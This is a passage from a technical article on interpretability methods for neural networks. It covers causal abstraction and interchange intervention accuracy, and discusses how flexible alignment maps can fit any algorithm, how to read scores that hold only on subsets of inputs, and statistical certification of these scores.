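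Both tests check the links between the part of the system that the explanation covers and the part it leaves out. If the left-out part can shift the covered part by at most $\varepsilon$ per layer, two runs with different left-out states can differ by at most twice the finite-depth decoupling bound. An explanation with weak enough links to the rest of the network must therefore pass.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the links are weak. The test averages over random values, so it can miss a strong link that matters only for rare combinations. It also measures only the high-level variables that $\tau$ keeps, so it can miss a strong link that affects only what $\tau$ discards. Finally, it checks influence only from the left-out part to the covered part. This is the direction that can make the explanation inaccurate, and the only one in which Ando and Fisher's theorem for one-way systems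 requires weak links.

In the test with unreachable states, the perturbations sometimes pushed the system into the same unusual states in which the broken explanation fails. This raised the error of the valid explanation too and made the two explanations harder to tell apart.

The ten systems also provide less evidence for the extra test than their number suggests. In most of them, the explanation leaves out nothing that the test could perturb. The gene network is the one clear exception, and the paper's statements about the adder are contradictory. The case for perturbing left-out variables therefore rests mainly on the hidden resource and the backup path, both of which Méloux and colleagues designed to require such perturbations.

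### Gases, heat and populations

Several of the benchmark systems change over time, which brings them closer to Simon and Ando's setting. One follows 1,000 particles moving at random in a box, sorts them into 50 bins and compares their density with the solution of the heat equation. Another does something similar for energy on a 16-by-16 lattice. Others include a lattice of magnetic spins, a population of individual predators and prey, and a gas of 128 particles.

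Causal abstraction metrics, including IIA, separated valid from broken versions best across the benchmark. But some of the broken versions are easy to detect, such as one that sets the diffusion rate to zero and another that makes it ten times too high. In the predator-prey system, IIA missed the hidden resource. The high-level variables are the initial and final populations, so copying an initial population from another run just starts a new run with different numbers. This can't test what happens when someone intervenes before the system has settled.

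The gas does show the effect of settling, although Méloux and colleagues report CAE for it, not IIA. Its high-level model is the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from volume and temperature. The error was 0.023 at low density and 0.592 when the gas was not in equilibrium. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of the particles, had nearly the same error out of equilibrium, 0.589, so a better formula for the aggregate variables didn't make up for particles that hadn't settled.

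The errors also grew as the gas became denser and its particles interacted more. The van der Waals equation stayed accurate at higher densities than the other law, but both failed above a density of about 0.45 in the simulation's units. Strong interactions therefore made these two laws wrong, though another law for the same three variables might still have worked.

### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

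In these tests, the researchers fix the correspondence between the two models in advance. With a trained network, researchers usually have to search for the correspondence, and the search can succeed too easily.

The search looks for an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of the new coordinates between runs and use $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the original ones. In distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task has a perfect alignment with every network that meets five assumptions:

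- The inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one set of activations that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The addition network shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds $x$ and $y$ first, but we want to claim that it adds $y$ and $z$ first. The activations at $L_1$ determine the input, so $\phi$ can compute $y + z$ and store it in one of the new coordinates. After we swap that coordinate, $\phi^{-1}$ can map the result to activations that produce the output our claim predicts, which exist by the third assumption. The swap succeeds even though $\phi$ did the addition that we attributed to the network.

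The theorem proves that such a map exists, but training might not find it. In the paper's experiments, which used reversible neural networks as maps, training often found one. One task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the IIA was 100% even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Of the Pythia models tested, which had 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest could do the task after training.

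In a second task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, the IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the network stored the variables. Even with random weights, the IIA exceeded 80%. The IIA for another algorithm, which only copies the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough.

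The same freedom makes weak coupling trivial. If different inputs always produce different activations, we can choose coordinates in every layer that list the original input. Each layer then copies its input, no block affects any other, and $\varepsilon$ is zero. All the computation happens in the final step from these coordinates to the answer.

Even rotations leave too much freedom if we choose a new one for every layer. Let a linear layer be

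$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 4 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

where each variable strongly affects the other. If we measure the layer's output along the perpendicular directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2.2\\ 0 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first variable no longer affects the second. Starting from these directions, we can repeat the step for each later layer and make any linear network look as if influence runs only one way.

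Weak coupling is therefore a substantive claim only under a restricted map. For the residual stream, a natural restriction is to use the same directions in every layer and require the links between blocks to be weak both ways. Most networks would fail that test for most choices of blocks, so passing it would be informative. We learn almost nothing from a perfect IIA under an arbitrary map, since a random network can achieve it.

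### How to restrict the map

The paper recommends linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, according to the paper, there is no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. Its results give some support to linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map had almost perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

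This suggests fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network as a control. If the untrained copy scores just as high, the high IIA comes from the map. Fernando and Guitchounts needed a similar comparison to interpret their communities of coordinates.

Testing on new kinds of input is another safeguard. The nonlinear map's IIA was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. Testing on ordinary held-out sentences hadn't exposed this problem, because they reused the names from training.

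Méloux and colleagues restrict their maps to non-overlapping groups of variables, perturb the left-out variables, and intervene on several variables at once. They say these steps reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because a complicated enough map can still pass.

A stronger restriction is to avoid learning directions from the intervention results at all. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) does this, mainly to save computing time. It measures how the output changes when each high-level variable is swapped and when activations at many places in the network are swapped. It then matches the two sets of effects. The candidate places are groups of neurons or the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Fitting, calibration and testing use separate sets of inputs.

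On a multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the restricted map came within 3.5 percentage points of the accuracy of full distributed alignment search. If that difference is typical, restricting the map need not reduce accuracy much.

### Exact on some inputs, wrong on others

Even with a suitable map, an intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for subsets of inputs on which the high-level model is right. Two inputs are *interchange-consistent* if, for every high-level variable, swapping in either direction gives the output the high-level model predicts. A subset is interchange-consistent if every pair in it is.

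They draw a graph with one point per input and a line between each consistent pair. By definition, a consistent subset is a group of points that are all joined to one another. Finding the largest such group is generally too slow, and one failed swap can break up a good group, so in their experiments they search for nearly consistent subsets, which have at least 98% of the possible lines.

In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute

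$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3.$$

They tried to locate $o_5$ at a place in layer 7 and got an IIA of about 0.78. On inputs where $o_1 \land o_2$ is false, $o_5$ equals $o_3$, so a place that holds only $o_3$ looks as if it holds $o_5$.

We can check this against the score. Suppose that $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are independent and each true half the time. Then $o_1 \land o_2$ has the same value in both runs for 62.5% of pairs, and every swap between them succeeds. For the other pairs, the swap succeeds half the time by chance. This predicts an IIA of about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The hypothesis was missing a variable, so the score doesn't mean it was 78% right about the computation. Li and colleagues recovered the full formula by adding $o_1 \land o_2$ and repeating the procedure.

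A mean error of 0.02 could be an error of 0.02 on every input, or an error of 1 on 2% of inputs and none on the others. If weak coupling keeps every logit within 0.02 of its correct value, the second case is impossible. An interchange-consistent subset guarantees little or no error inside the subset but doesn't limit the error outside it. This guarantee covers only swaps in which both the base and source inputs belong to the subset.

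A subset can also be consistent for a trivial reason. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the high-level variable was the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping activations between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the language, so a part of the network that holds no information about language would pass.

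The subsets were more informative in a task where Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieved an item from one of ten groups in a text. The hypothesis was that the model finds the item by the position of its group. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent. The hypothesis held for the first three groups and the last one, but not for the six in between. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal features which new inputs belonged to the good subset. Swaps among the inputs it selected had an IIA of 98%, so the subset wasn't just a product of searching one sample for agreement.

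Aggregation theory could use such subsets. The coupling strength $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all inputs, but a link may be active for only some of them. In the logic task, $o_3$ has no effect on the answer when $o_1 \land o_2$ is true. A bound for each subset could therefore be much tighter than one for all inputs, as long as interventions don't move the network from one subset to another.

### What sampling can certify

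Any IIA from a sample of swaps has some uncertainty. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee treats IIA as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. If we fix the number of swaps $n$ in advance, the sample average $\hat\theta$ and the true average $\theta$ satisfy

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 95% confidence, 1,000 swaps give a margin of about 0.043, and a margin of 0.01 needs about 18,400.

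Researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes this interval invalid. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which remain valid however often researchers check the results. The simplest kind spreads the allowed 5% chance of error over all possible stopping times. After 5,000 swaps, its margin is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for the fixed interval.

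A more efficient method uses an imaginary gambler who bets against a proposed value of the average. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The method therefore rules out a value once the gambler has multiplied the stake by 20 betting against it. This happens quickly when scores vary little.

Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a digit classifier, choosing those whose activations varied least, and compared the smaller network with the original. When each remaining unit was swapped with probability 0.1, the two networks agreed on 99.0% of interventions. The betting method certified at least 95% agreement after 252 swaps, while the simpler method needed 6,888. When the swap probability was 0.5, agreement fell to 68.9%. Both figures are correct for their own distribution of interventions, so a certified score means little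 unless that distribution is also given.

The method also lets researchers sample likely failures more often and then reweight the results, so that the average still refers to the original distribution. If they try many locations and report the best, they must widen the intervals. With 100 locations, the simplest correction makes a fixed-sample interval about 1.5 times as wide. Asiaee stresses that none of this shows whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure. The perfect scores of random networks under nonlinear maps could have very narrow intervals.

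Sampling works well for putting an upper bound on the failure rate. If 3,000 random interventions produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of cases fail, regardless of the network's size. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this with compiled transformers that ranked the numbers in a list. Their wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest, and the number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to the length of the list.

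But no sample can rule out a rare failure, or a failure under interventions outside the distribution. A worst-case bound can rule out both, provided that $\varepsilon$ and $K$ are maxima over all the states that can occur. If researchers estimate them from a sample, the true maxima may be higher, and the guarantee is again only statistical. The bound may also be far too pessimistic, as it was in the four-state example.

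Weak links could still make an exhaustive check possible where we could otherwise only sample. Suppose two blocks each receive one of 1,000 inputs. That gives a million joint inputs and a trillion ordered pairs of joint inputs to test with swaps. If cutting the links between the blocks introduces only a small, known error, we can check each block separately, with a million pairs for each.
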